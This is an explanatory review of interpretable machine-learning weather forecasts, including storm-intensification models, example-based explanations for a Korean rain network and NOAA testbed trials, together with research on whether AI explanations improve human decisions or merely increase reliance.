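Horinouchi and colleagues compared their scheme only with linear methods. *Causal-prior-constrained deep learning for rapid-intensification warning* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an opaque alternative, which averages five neural networks that use satellite images and data on the storm, atmosphere and ocean. Li, Jin and colleagues measured its Brier skill score, which compares the squared error of its probabilities with that of always forecasting the long-term frequency of rapid intensification. A score of 0 means no improvement over that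 baseline, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | What a forecaster can read | Brier skill score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five neural networks | Little directly | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Horinouchi and colleagues | Which conditions the storm meets | 0.14 | – |
| Linear discriminant analysis (best version) | Weight of each predictor | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression | Weight of each predictor | −2.07 | 0.83 |

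The scores cover 2020 to 2024, though those for the scoring rule are based on slightly fewer cases. The rule had an advantage because its developers had used data up to 2021, which overlaps with this period. It may also have had a disadvantage because Li and colleagues rebuilt it from the published conditions and applied it to their own data.

The difference in skill can't be attributed to readability alone, because the networks received satellite images while the rule had only twelve numbers. A fairer test of readability would give an opaque model the same twelve predictors. The result also depends on whose wind data is used. With data from the China Meteorological Administration instead of US agencies, the rule scored 0.134 and the networks only 0.092. The networks still detected more events at the same rate of false detections, so their lower score was mainly due to their probabilities.

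### Reading a logistic regression

Logistic regression is simpler still. It calculates the probability *p* from

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots$$

The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds, and raising *x₁* by one unit multiplies the odds by *e* to the power *b₁*. If *b₁* is 0.7, the odds roughly double, so a probability of 10% becomes 18% and one of 50% becomes 67%. The user can calculate the effect of any change in the inputs by hand.

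The regression scores −2.07 in the table largely because Li and colleagues trained it as if rapid intensification were as common as its absence, although it follows only about 8% of cases. This makes the probabilities far too high, and a storm with a true chance of 8% gets about 50%. The training hardly affects how the model ranks storms, and the AUC of 0.83 matches that of the other linear models, so the score does not show that this form is bad at forecasting. A simple recalibration would correct most of the error, but the AUC would still be below the networks' 0.90.

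Better inputs can matter as much as a more complex model. *Benchmarking Tropical Cyclone Rapid Intensification with Satellite Images and Attention-based Deep Models* (2019) describes research in which adding four to six predictors from satellite microwave sensors improved a logistic model's performance in the Atlantic by 53.5% to 103%. Combining models also helps, but it makes the result harder to read. Slides from NOAA (2025) describe an operational US forecast that averages a logistic model with two other statistical models, so a forecaster who wants to know why the average rose has to examine all three.

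The sign of a coefficient can mislead even when the estimate is sound. In regressions by Li and colleagues, a warmer storm core was associated with less strengthening over the next 24 hours but higher odds of rapid intensification. Both can be true because storms with warm cores tend to be strong already, so they strengthen less on average but can still have a higher chance of a large jump. A forecaster who knew only the first coefficient could take a warm core as a sign that rapid intensification was unlikely.

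Some hybrid designs make only part of the calculation readable. In *FAST-ML* (2026), a learned model estimates environmental factors that control a storm's growth, and a physics-based hurricane model uses them to calculate the storm's intensity. A forecaster could inspect the estimated factors, although the learned step that produces them may remain opaque. The hybrid's probability forecasts were competitive with those of a leading AI weather model.

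### Networks that compare storms with examples

Designers can make an image network partly readable by building in comparisons with training images. Rudin describes a network that identifies birds using prototypes, which are parts of training images that the network selects as typical of each species. It compares parts of a new photograph with these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. The user can see that the network classified a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resembled those of particular sparrows in the training data. The network actually bases its decision on these similarities, and Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the opaque networks they were adapted from.

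The same patch of cloud can mean something different over the tropical Pacific than over Europe. In 2022, Elizabeth Barnes and colleagues therefore adapted the design so that the network compares the input with prototypes at particular locations. A user can then see which past pattern the input resembles and where the resemblance matters.

Prototypes make only part of the network readable. The network measures similarity using its internal numbers, so a user can see that it treats two cloud patterns as alike, but not whether this is because of the clouds' shape, their temperature or an artefact of the satellite image.

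Comparison with examples can also reduce forecast skill. *AI from Institute of Oceanology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences* (Baker, 2025) describes a rapid-intensification model based on "contrastive learning", which trains a network to tell similar pairs of cases from dissimilar ones. The model compares a storm with ten reference cases and forecasts rapid intensification if at least six comparisons support it. Its developers reported that it detected 91% of events and falsely detected rapid intensification in 9.4% of the other cases.

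When Li and colleagues rebuilt the model, it detected a similar share of events but falsely detected events in about half of the other cases. An ordinary network with the same inputs ranked storms better, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.71–0.75. The released code was incomplete and partly contradicted the published description, so the rebuilt model may differ from the original. The results still show that a design based on comparisons is not automatically as accurate as a direct one.

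### Similar past cases for a Korean rain model

Examples can also be used to explain a model after it has been trained. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) worked with the Korea Meteorological Administration to explain a network that forecasts rain up to six hours ahead from radar images. Their software, described in *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models*, finds past cases that the network represents similarly to the one being explained. It labels them with weather mechanisms, or concepts, such as a typhoon or a stationary front. The team had earlier tested an explanation interface with four forecasters.

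The software first divides the radar image into separate areas of rain and extracts the network's internal numbers for each area. For each of 63 concepts, a linear classifier then estimates the probability that the concept applies to that area. The classifiers were trained on labels in forecasters' reports and studies of Korean rainfall. A sparse autoencoder instead finds features first, and people name them afterwards.

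To find similar cases, the software selects the internal numbers that best distinguish the most probable concepts. It then calculates the distance

$$d = \sum_{i \in P}(z_i - z'_i)^2$$

where *P* is the selected set, *zᵢ* is a number for the current case and *z′ᵢ* is the same number for a past case. With 300 selected numbers, a search takes 1.5 seconds instead of 6.8. The user sees the three nearest cases, each with its five most probable concepts. Because the nearest match is often the same storm an hour earlier, the team also added a filter that can require cases to be at least a month apart.

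Kim and colleagues tested agreement with domain knowledge in several ways. The concept classifiers were right 77% of the time on average, more often than two more complex types. However, each one only detects whether a single concept applies. If each one wrongly detected its concept in 23% of the cases where that concept was absent, an area of rain with one true concept would also get about 14 false ones. Showing only the five most probable concepts hides most of these errors, but the remaining labels may still be wrong.

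On average, only 47% of the three nearest cases had the same expert label as the current case. This is far better than random selection from dozens of concepts, and some mismatches may involve closely related types of rain. Still, a forecaster can expect at least one of the three examples to have a different label.

The team also changed the model's internal numbers in the direction associated with each concept and checked whether the forecast of heavy rain increased. Typhoons, fronts and isolated thunderstorms had a strong influence, as meteorologists would expect. The general concept of convection did not, although it is important for heavy rain. Kim and colleagues suggest that the convection examples came from too many different stages of development. They compared the concepts only with one another, so the test does not show how much a random change of the same size would affect the forecast.

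The classifiers failed most clearly on the bright band, a layer of melting snow that looks like heavy rain on radar. They labelled such cases as convection with almost 100% probability, and five versions of the classifier gave nearly the same results. Kim and colleagues propose using this pattern to find measurement errors. But real convection could produce the same high-probability label, so a forecaster would need other data to tell the two apart.

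### What a similar case can and cannot tell a forecaster

Forecasters have long used analogues, which are past days with similar weather maps, to judge what might happen next. The Korean software instead finds cases that the network represents similarly, whether or not the atmosphere was similar. These cases can help a forecaster notice, for example, that the network is treating a summer thunderstorm like frontal rain, but they are weaker evidence than analogues of how the storm will develop.

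Radar is the network's only weather input, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Two areas of rain can look the same on radar even though one is moving into moist, unstable air and the other into dry, stable air. The first may grow while the second dies out. A traditional analogue based on maps of wind, temperature and humidity is more likely to distinguish them, but even a close match can be a poor guide to what happens next in an unstable situation, where small differences grow quickly.

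The software also returns the nearest cases however far away they are. For an unprecedented storm, the best match may be a poor one, so users need to see the distance as well as the image. Three cases are too few to estimate a risk. If 30% of truly similar storms cause flooding, there is a 34% chance that none of the three examples did.

Past cases would be more useful if forecasters could also see how accurate the model's forecasts for them were. If the network had forecast too much rain in most of a larger set of similar cases, a forecaster would have a reason to lower the current forecast. Showing this accuracy would also provide the verification that forecasters in the study by Cains and colleagues wanted more than heatmaps. The interface that Kim and colleagues describe displays the radar images and concepts of similar cases, but its listed functions do not include showing how accurate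 the model's forecasts were for those cases.

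## What forecasters did when they were given explanations

In May 2022, forecasters at NOAA's Hazardous Weather Testbed in the United States drew real-time storm forecasts with explanations of a learned model available on their screens. Forecasters and researchers test experimental tools there for several weeks each spring. In *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance*, Flora, Gallo and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts against storm reports and compared participants who had the model's guidance with those who did not.

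### Two groups and a clickable graphic

Both groups could use the physics-based Warn-on-Forecast System. The experimental group also had the team's learned models, which gave each predicted storm track a probability of a tornado, severe hail or severe wind.

Each group had two National Weather Service forecasters and four to six other participants, such as researchers and model developers. The organisers assigned participants at random, and everyone spent part of the week in each group. The groups met in separate video calls. Every weekday for five weeks, participants drew maps, called outlooks, showing the probability of each hazard in two one-hour periods of the late afternoon. They had an hour to draw a first version and another hour to update it.

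When members of the experimental group clicked on a storm track, a graphic showed where the storm's values for five predictors lay within the range of past storms that had produced the hazard. The team chose the five predictors by combining several importance rankings with their own judgement, and used the same five for every storm and for both the logistic regression and the random forest.

The graphic compared a storm with past storms that had produced the hazard, but didn't show how much each feature contributed to the model's prediction. If a storm has stronger low-level rotation than 80% of past tornadic storms, the forecaster learns that it resembles them in this respect, but not how many percentage points rotation added to the model's probability. The forecaster also can't tell whether the same value is common in storms that don't produce tornadoes, because the comparison leaves them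 out.

An unusually high value can lower the predicted probability, as strong reflectivity at 3–5 km did in the hail regression from the team's earlier work. A graphic that compares values with past storms would not show this, and a forecaster would naturally assume that the high value raised the probability.

### Better outlooks and similar confidence

The main measure of skill was the area under a precision-recall curve. Each point on the curve corresponds to a probability threshold for converting the forecasts to yes or no. It shows the share of events that the forecasts detected and the share of "yes" forecasts that came true. Like the score the team preferred in its earlier work, this area does not count correct forecasts of quiet weather.

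The table gives the results for the National Weather Service forecasters. The gain is relative to the forecasters who did not have the learned guidance, and the last column describes how everyone in the experimental group rated that guidance.

| Hazard | AUC with guidance | Gain in precision-recall area | Typical rating of the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hail | 0.91 | 20–25% | Very useful |
| Wind | 0.90 | 20–25% | Very useful |
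| Tornado | 0.83 | Over 50% | Somewhat useful |

The tornado figure is the least certain, because the forecast periods contained only 70 tornado reports, compared with 815 wind reports. The forecasters with guidance also had the most reliable probabilities for all three hazards. When participants graded the previous day's outlooks, they gave these forecasters significantly higher marks. The averaged outlooks of the other participants with guidance scored about as well as or better than those of Weather Service forecasters without it.

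On 3 May, the guidance highlighted north-west Ohio, where the physics-based system had only a weak wind signal. Forecasters with guidance included the area in their outlooks, and damaging winds occurred there. On 26 May, forecasters without guidance drew a wind area six times as large as those with guidance did, and the smaller area matched the reports better. The guidance therefore did not consistently lead forecasters to draw larger or smaller areas.

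The wind result needs some caution because people sometimes report severe wind when a tree has fallen, and weaker winds can also bring down trees. The models were trained on such reports, and the experiment scored the outlooks against reports too. Flora and colleagues point out that the guidance may therefore have improved agreement with the reports more than it improved forecasts of truly severe wind.

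Skill improved without a clear gain in confidence. Both groups were moderately confident in their outlooks, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Yet most of the experimental group said that the guidance had a positive effect on their confidence. The comparison between groups did not confirm that effect, which is a reason for caution about studies that only ask users whether an explanation helped.

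The experimental group also looked at more products from the Warn-on-Forecast System, often reporting 11 or more, while the control group commonly reported ten or fewer. The team had expected the opposite, because the learned models already combine many of these fields. It suggests that participants consulted other products to check guidance that surprised them, as it may have in Ohio.

### How participants used the graphics

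Of 122 respondents, 104 reported using the explanation graphics, but this figure overstates how much they relied on them. Many participants commented that they had barely used the graphics, or not at all, because the graphics were unfamiliar and they were unsure how the information should change their outlooks.

The second reason involves design as much as training. A forecaster who learns that a storm's rotation is typical of past tornadic storms still has to decide whether to raise the probability, and the graphic includes no rule for when to depart from the model. The model's probability usually reflects the rotation already, so raising it would count the same evidence twice.

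Even among those who used the graphics, many said the graphics had no effect on their confidence. Those who reported a positive effect often said they now understood the model's inputs better, while others complained of too much information. Most participants rated the graphics at least somewhat useful for every hazard, though the ratings were slightly lower than those for the guidance itself.

The team also showed participants a picture of two designs, one with the same predictors for every storm and one with predictors chosen for each storm. The storm-specific version was the most common choice, followed by "no preference". One participant would have used the fixed set near the centre of a severe wind threat and the storm-specific set where strong winds are rare. This makes sense because a fixed list describes the model's usual behaviour and may leave out whatever makes an unusual storm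 dangerous.

### What the comparison could not separate

The experimental group received the probability guidance and the explanatory graphics together, so the trial cannot show what the graphics contributed. The better outlooks may have come entirely from the probabilities, and the graphics may have added nothing or even made the outlooks slightly worse. A third group with the probabilities but no graphics would have allowed the trial to measure the effect of the graphics.

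Comparing frequent and infrequent users of the graphics within the experimental group would not solve the problem. People may have opened the graphics mainly for difficult storms, so frequent use could be associated with worse forecasts even if the graphics helped.

Other features of the trial make even the effect of the guidance somewhat uncertain. Both groups used the same website, and only an honour system kept the control group from looking at the learned guidance. The experimental group's outlooks may have been better partly because its members read more products, although Flora and colleagues cite earlier research that found no significant relationship between the number of products viewed and forecast quality. The participants had volunteered for a programme that tests new tools, so they may have been more willing than other forecasters to accept the guidance.

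Flora and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have trusted the guidance too much. When the experts with guidance forecast poorly, the experts without it also did poorly, so the guidance did not obviously cause mistakes that others avoided. However, the team did not design the trial to detect overreliance, and tests for overreliance in other professions include cases in which the model is known to be wrong.

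### Three prototypes for Korean forecasters

In the Korean interface study, Kim and colleagues first asked users what they wanted and then built explanations to match. They held sixteen online meetings with the National Institute of Meteorological Sciences, which had built the rain network, and three with outside experts. Users asked about the network's performance by type of rain, its reasoning, and its confidence at each location. Forecasters wanted to see the reasoning so that they could find the early signs of a developing storm and know which places to watch more closely.

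For the first request, the team trained a classifier to recognise five types of rainfall, such as a monsoon front or an isolated thunderstorm, and displayed the network's past performance for the current type. The classifier was 93% accurate, but some types had few examples. The network's one-hour forecasts were best for inland cyclones, which had only 24 labelled cases.

For the second request, they compared attribution methods with a deletion test on the radar input and chose integrated gradients, which scored best. The test ranks the methods they tried but doesn't measure how close the integrated gradients maps came to a perfect explanation.

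Experts then examined the maps for selected cases of heavy rain. In one case, moist air from the seas on both sides of Korea met over a mountain range, and the attribution map highlighted where the air was rising. In a monsoon case, the map highlighted the edge of the radar's coverage, probably because the rain was arriving from beyond it. Kim and colleagues consider this an artefact. A forecaster could easily mistake the bright edge for the start of a storm.

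Averaging the maps over 75 cases gave a more useful result, which a forecaster can apply without reading a heatmap during a shift. The network relied mainly on radar data within about 150 km of the forecast location, and more on data to the west, where Korea's weather usually comes from. Rain moving at 60 km an hour covers 150 km in two and a half hours. For forecasts three or more hours ahead, the network may therefore have to predict rain that has not yet entered the area it uses.

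For the third request, the team adjusted the network's probabilities so that they better matched how often it was right. This reduced the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 0.32 to 0.003 for forecasts six hours ahead, but only from 0.232 to 0.168 for forecasts four hours ahead. Such calibration can help a user decide whether to believe a forecast, although it does not describe how the network reached it.

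Four forecasters from the Korea Meteorological Administration then rated three clickable prototypes on five-point scales:

- **Prototype A** showed only the rain forecast.
- **Prototype B** added panels for past performance, attribution and confidence.
- **Prototype C** simplified the attribution panel and added other weather maps that the forecasters had asked for.

The forecasters found B and C more trustworthy than A. The past performance and confidence panels increased their trust somewhat, but the forecasters found the attribution panel hard to understand. They thought they probably wouldn't use the attribution and confidence panels in practice, because interpreting them would take too much effort when decisions are urgent.

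Kim and colleagues conclude that the explanations "increase decision utility and user trust". The evidence for decision utility is weak because nobody made or scored a forecast with the prototypes. The evidence on trust comes from four people, so one forecaster changing an answer by one point would move the average by 0.25. Prototype C also changed several things at once, and its extra weather maps could have increased trust even if the explanations had no effect.

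Users struggled with the attribution panel's maps even though the method had done well in the deletion test, which makes the result more informative than the small sample suggests. The team suggests that this is partly because the network's only input was radar, so the maps could show where existing rain mattered but not the moisture or converging winds that make new rain develop. The panel could therefore be faithful to the network and still not help forecasters with their question about the early signs of a storm.

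### What raised trust in the US interviews

Cains and colleagues studied an earlier stage, when forecasters first encounter a new product. Of their 16 interviewees, seven looked at a random forest that predicted hail, and nine looked at an image-based neural network that classified storms by type, such as supercells (storms with rotating updrafts) or lines of storms. Each person rated the product's trustworthiness from 0 to 10, read notes about it while thinking aloud, and rated it again.

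| Subject of the note | Shown to | Trust rose for |
|---|---|---|
| Verification results | 16 | 14 |
| Modelling technique | 16 | 13 |
| Training | 16 | 11 |
| Developers | 16 | 11 |
| Interactive display of storm types | 9 | 9 |
| Input variables of the hail model | 7 | 5 |

The first trust ratings ranged from 2 to 8 and the final ones from 3.5 to 9. Nearly every kind of information raised trust for most readers, including information about who had built the model. A developer's good reputation does not help a forecaster decide whether a particular hail forecast is right, though it may be some evidence of the model's quality. No one used either product to make a forecast, so the interviews could not show whether trust rose more for accurate than for inaccurate guidance.

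Two of the seven people who read about the hail model's inputs said the list made no difference because they still did not know how sensitive the model was to each input. Importance rankings and effect curves could supply that information. Other forecasters were reassured to see variables they would use themselves. They were judging whether the inputs were plausible, but a model with plausible inputs can still get the direction of an input's effect wrong.

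One interviewee gave a good example of when a local explanation might help. The image network indicated a supercell behind the leading line of storms, where the forecaster would not normally expect one. If the forecaster had known the inputs, they could have checked whether a strong rotating updraft in the underlying forecast was responsible. An explanation that pointed to the updraft field would have led them to it, and they could then have judged whether the rotation was realistic.

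Another forecaster wanted to know the inputs because, if the product already combined wind shear and instability, they would not need to check them separately. This could save time during an event, but it would also remove a chance to notice a faulty input. In the 2022 testbed, people with learned guidance looked at more products, so the time saving did not appear.

Some interviewees cared much less about how guidance works. One said there was no need to know what went into a model if it performed well. Another wanted to understand a model at first, but found this less important after coming to trust it. The same forecaster raised their rating of the hail model from 2 to 8 after reading the notes, but still wanted personal experience with it before trusting it further.

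### How much transparency matters compared with performance

Researchers have often suggested that forecasters hesitate to adopt learned models because the models are opaque. Harrison, McGovern and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with a survey at the 2021 testbed, reported in *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology*. They asked participants how they evaluate new products and whether they judge learned models differently from traditional ones. The participants were 133 forecasters, researchers and students, according to McGovern's slides, *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* (2025).

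The survey found few differences in how people evaluated the two kinds of product. Larger differences would be likely if forecasters distrusted learned models mainly because they could not see inside them. Harrison and colleagues still emphasise the need for explainable product behaviour and thorough training, but their results suggest that these needs are not specific to machine learning. Forecasters, researchers and academics differed more clearly about what would make a new product succeed, so developers may misjudge which explanations forecasters want.

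The word "explainable" can cause misunderstandings. For *Forecaster Perceptions of Trustworthiness, Explainability, and Interpretability* (2024), Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed more than 25 US forecasters and asked what the word meant to them. Preliminary results suggest that forecasters thought more about their experience with a product, its display, and its role in conversations with colleagues and emergency managers than about technical understanding of the model, which was the focus of researchers' definitions. A forecaster who asks for explainable guidance may want reasons to pass on to an emergency manager, and a heatmap of gradients would be of little use for that.

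*Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute* (2026) describes workshops that Remes, Køltzow and colleagues held with 50 forecasters in Bergen in December 2024 and Oslo in June 2025. They asked the forecasters what it would take for them to trust AI forecasts as much as traditional ones.

The forecasters wanted learned models to be systematically verified against observations and physics-based models, and to perform at least as well as the existing system. They asked for case studies of extreme weather and a trial period of at least 6 to 12 months in which they could use both kinds of model side by side. They also wanted physically realistic and consistent forecasts, and clear information about the training data, including whether it contained extreme events.

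Remes and colleagues connect the requests for transparency and physical consistency with explainable AI. Neither request requires an attribution map, though, because documentation could describe the training data and direct checks of the forecast fields could test their consistency. The workshops may have encouraged answers about verification, because they began with presentations on it and verification specialists helped run them. Even so, the Norwegian answers resemble those from the US interviews, where people also gave great weight to verification and personal experience.

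### Later testbed evaluations

In 2024, participants at the Hazardous Weather Testbed compared week-ahead forecasts from three global AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, with those of the GFS, the main US physics-based global model. McGovern reports that the GFS received the highest average rating, though GraphCast's was statistically similar. Participants chose the GFS as the best model on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast on four.

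Participants preferred the GFS more often than it scored better on objective measures, probably because its maps contained more of the realistic detail that learned models tend to smooth out. If forecasters judge explanations in the same way, a detailed explanation map with familiar weather features could win their trust whether or not it is faithful to the model. The 2024 evaluation assessed the quality of the forecasts, so it did not test this.

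The 2025 programme addressed a similar question with more models. NOAA (2025) describes a comparison of five AI models' forecasts seven days ahead, including how the forecasts depended on the starting conditions. In spring 2026, the testbed was due to evaluate AI-based forecasts of tornadoes, hail and damaging winds up to a week ahead, according to NSF NCAR's *Identifying severe weather hazards further in the future with AI* (2026). Forecasters have much more time to study an explanation when preparing a week-ahead outlook than when issuing a warning, so these outlooks would be a good setting for testing forecasters with and without explanations.

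### Time pressure and information overload

Forecasters have to fit an explanation in among everything else on their screens. The Korea Meteorological Administration produces about 2.2 terabytes of data a day for forecasting. One US interviewee's office sometimes examined a new tool after an event to see whether it would have helped. Another interviewee sometimes wanted to know more about what went into particular products but had no time to learn it during high-impact weather.

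Some participants at the 2022 testbed complained of information overload even though they had an hour for each version of their outlooks and none of the other duties of a forecasting office. A forecaster deciding on a tornado warning has minutes, so the same graphic would probably be harder to use in that job. However, the participants had at most two or three days to get used to it.

Flora and colleagues cite research in which forecasters gradually learned which Warn-on-Forecast products to focus on, and this reduced their mental workload. They suggest that explanations might eventually save time by providing context that forecasters would otherwise look for elsewhere. The 2022 experiment did not measure workload directly, and the larger number of products viewed is not evidence that explanations save new users time.

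The Norwegian forecasters said they wanted better access to information that fits their work, not necessarily more data. They suggested maps of how well each model had performed over the previous six hours, and a way to look up how the models had handled similar weather situations. Both would help forecasters decide how much to rely on a model for the current forecast without having to interpret its internal calculations.

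Showing an explanation only on request, as the clickable graphic did, at least keeps it out of the way when the guidance agrees with everything else. During an event, explanations are most promising for forecasts that look wrong, such as the supercell behind the line of storms. The forecaster already has a question then, and the explanation can be as short as the name of the field to check.

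## Whether explanations improve decisions or only acceptance

The testbed and Korean studies could not show whether explanations led forecasters to better decisions, but researchers in other fields have tested this directly. In most of their trials, good reliance means accepting guidance when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) calls this "appropriate reliance". Accepting wrong guidance is overreliance, and rejecting correct guidance is underreliance.

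### How accuracy can rise without better judgement

Suppose a forecaster decides whether to warn for each of 100 storms, using guidance that is right for 80 of them. The decision is yes or no, so rejecting wrong guidance gives the right answer. A forecaster who accepts 85% of the right guidance and 50% of the wrong guidance makes 68 + 10 = 78 correct decisions. The table shows how two different explanations might change these results.

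| | Right guidance accepted | Wrong guidance accepted | Correct decisions | Accuracy when guidance is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85% | 50% | 68 + 10 = 78 | 50% |
| Persuasive explanation | 95% | 85% | 76 + 3 = 79 | 15% |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 90% | 35% | 72 + 13 = 85 | 65% |

The persuasive explanation would slightly raise the forecaster's overall accuracy, though it would stay below the 80 that the guidance scores alone. But the forecaster would catch only 3 of the guidance's 20 errors instead of 10, and a trial that measured only overall accuracy would not show this.

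In general, if the guidance is right in a share *p* of cases, and the forecaster accepts a share *a* of the right guidance and *b* of the wrong guidance,

$$\text{accuracy} = pa + (1-p)(1-b)$$

With *p* = 0.8, accepting right guidance one percentage point more often raises accuracy four times as much as accepting wrong guidance one point more often lowers it. An explanation that added 10 points to both acceptance rates would therefore raise accuracy from 78% to 84% without changing the gap between them. Telling people that the model is usually right might have the same effect, so trials need to report *a* and *b* separately. Trials are also more informative when people and the AI are about equally accurate, because people then gain little by accepting everything.

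### Acceptance of right and wrong advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law-school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Every assisted group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some groups also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or a short argument.

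In tasks using beer reviews, book reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer did not significantly improve people's accuracy over showing its confidence, even when a person had written the explanation. For beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% with the words that supported the AI's answer highlighted. The AI alone was right 84% of the time. For beer reviews and law questions, explanations improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. For book reviews, explanations improved accuracy on the AI's errors by about 5%, possibly because most people could spot those errors anyway.

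Explanations written by a language model had a similar effect in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). In this trial, 320 people predicted whether someone had an income above a certain level or whether a student passed a course. They saw the AI's prediction alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often. An exploratory analysis suggested that when people followed the AI more often with explanations, much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

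Explanations may also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, while their confidence rose.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one kind of advice and by 3.8 with another. However, their effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When advice is right more often than wrong, accepting more of it indiscriminately also raises appropriate reliance, so the gain is not evidence that people became better at spotting errors.

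Two meta-analyses suggest that these trials are fairly typical. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) found that explanations added little to the benefit of the AI's advice, and that studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes and found that people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was 0.29 when the AI gave explanations. But where people were more accurate than the AI on their own, the combination did better than either alone. This gives some reason to hope that guidance will help forecasters in situations where they still outperform it.

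### Heatmaps in medicine

Researchers have tested heatmaps on doctors much more often than on forecasters. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 when a heatmap showed which parts of the chest X-ray the model used.

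The team also gave the clinicians deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Without explanations, these models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. With heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The difference of about two points could easily be chance, although the trial does not rule out a benefit of up to seven points.

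*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) analysed 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists who read mammograms with simulated AI suggestions. About a quarter of the suggestions were wrong. In one of the two experiments, some participants saw only the suggestion, some could also open a heatmap, and others could open both a heatmap and a list of case attributes. The radiologists tended to follow the suggestions, right or wrong, whichever display they had. The heatmaps were plausible, but a senior radiologist had drawn them by hand, so the experiment did not test whether heatmaps faithful to a real model would help.

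*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies with clinicians. Of the 33 that assessed trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. The review also lists 23 of 34 studies as showing better diagnoses, but not all of that improvement came from the explanations. In one of these studies, 35 neurosurgeons working on their own were right about 82.5% of brain scans. That rose to 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a SmoothGrad map as well. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decision changes the maps prompted were incorrect.

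Forty-five physicians in a working emergency department did not change their diagnoses when they received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps. Only six of the 51 studies included experiments to test safety, for example by showing clinicians wrong predictions, and two of those six found a benefit.

Information about an AI's certainty may be more useful than a heatmap of what influenced its output. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a heatmap alone did not improve radiologists' judgement of suspicious breast lesions, but adding the AI's certainty to the heatmap raised accuracy by 2.8%. The radiologists' willingness to change a diagnosis depended most on the certainty. Surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* rated saliency maps,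 a similar kind of display, the least effective of several they saw. One complained that the map showed where the AI was looking "but not whether it’s confident about its predictions".

### When explanations make errors cheaper to check

In the leading account of these mixed results, Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking an explanation takes about as much effort as solving the problem, many people will accept the AI's answer without checking it.

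Five experiments with 731 people used mazes with four possible exits and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not clearly change overreliance. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. A written list of moves, such as "left, up, right", did not help, because participants had to trace the moves themselves. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. But the color change practically marks the error, and a real model could do that only if it could detect its own mistake.

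*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) shows that people can miss an AI's error even when it is easy to check. In its trial, 199 people had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals and replace it. In a quarter of the scored cases, the simulated AI failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing another. Participants could find the error by comparing the photograph with the displayed list of ingredients the AI had recognised. Yet in these cases they chose the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people without AI. Every AI group also saw explanations, so the trial cannot show whether the explanations made the advice more or less harmful.

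Buçinca and colleagues tried three ways to make people think more: answering before seeing the AI's suggestion, waiting 30 seconds for it, or clicking a button to request it. Together, these raised the share of right choices from 8% to 27% when the AI was wrong. However, participants tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. In the maze experiments, raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

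The biased pneumonia model suggests that users must also know what an error looks like. Everyone knows that a route through a maze cannot cross a wall, but a clinician looking at the heatmap had to notice that it highlighted bone and then realise that low bone density was not a sign of pneumonia. Although the heatmap took little effort to read, interpreting it required knowledge of both the disease and how models can go wrong.

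Some explanations that encourage comparison have helped. Ud Din and colleagues report two such studies. In one, similar past cases raised the accuracy of 16 readers from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, showing ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis improved both their accuracy and the match between trust and reliability. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that examples work better than heatmaps, but both samples were small, and the 2026 meta-analysis of task performance found no significant difference between types of explanation.

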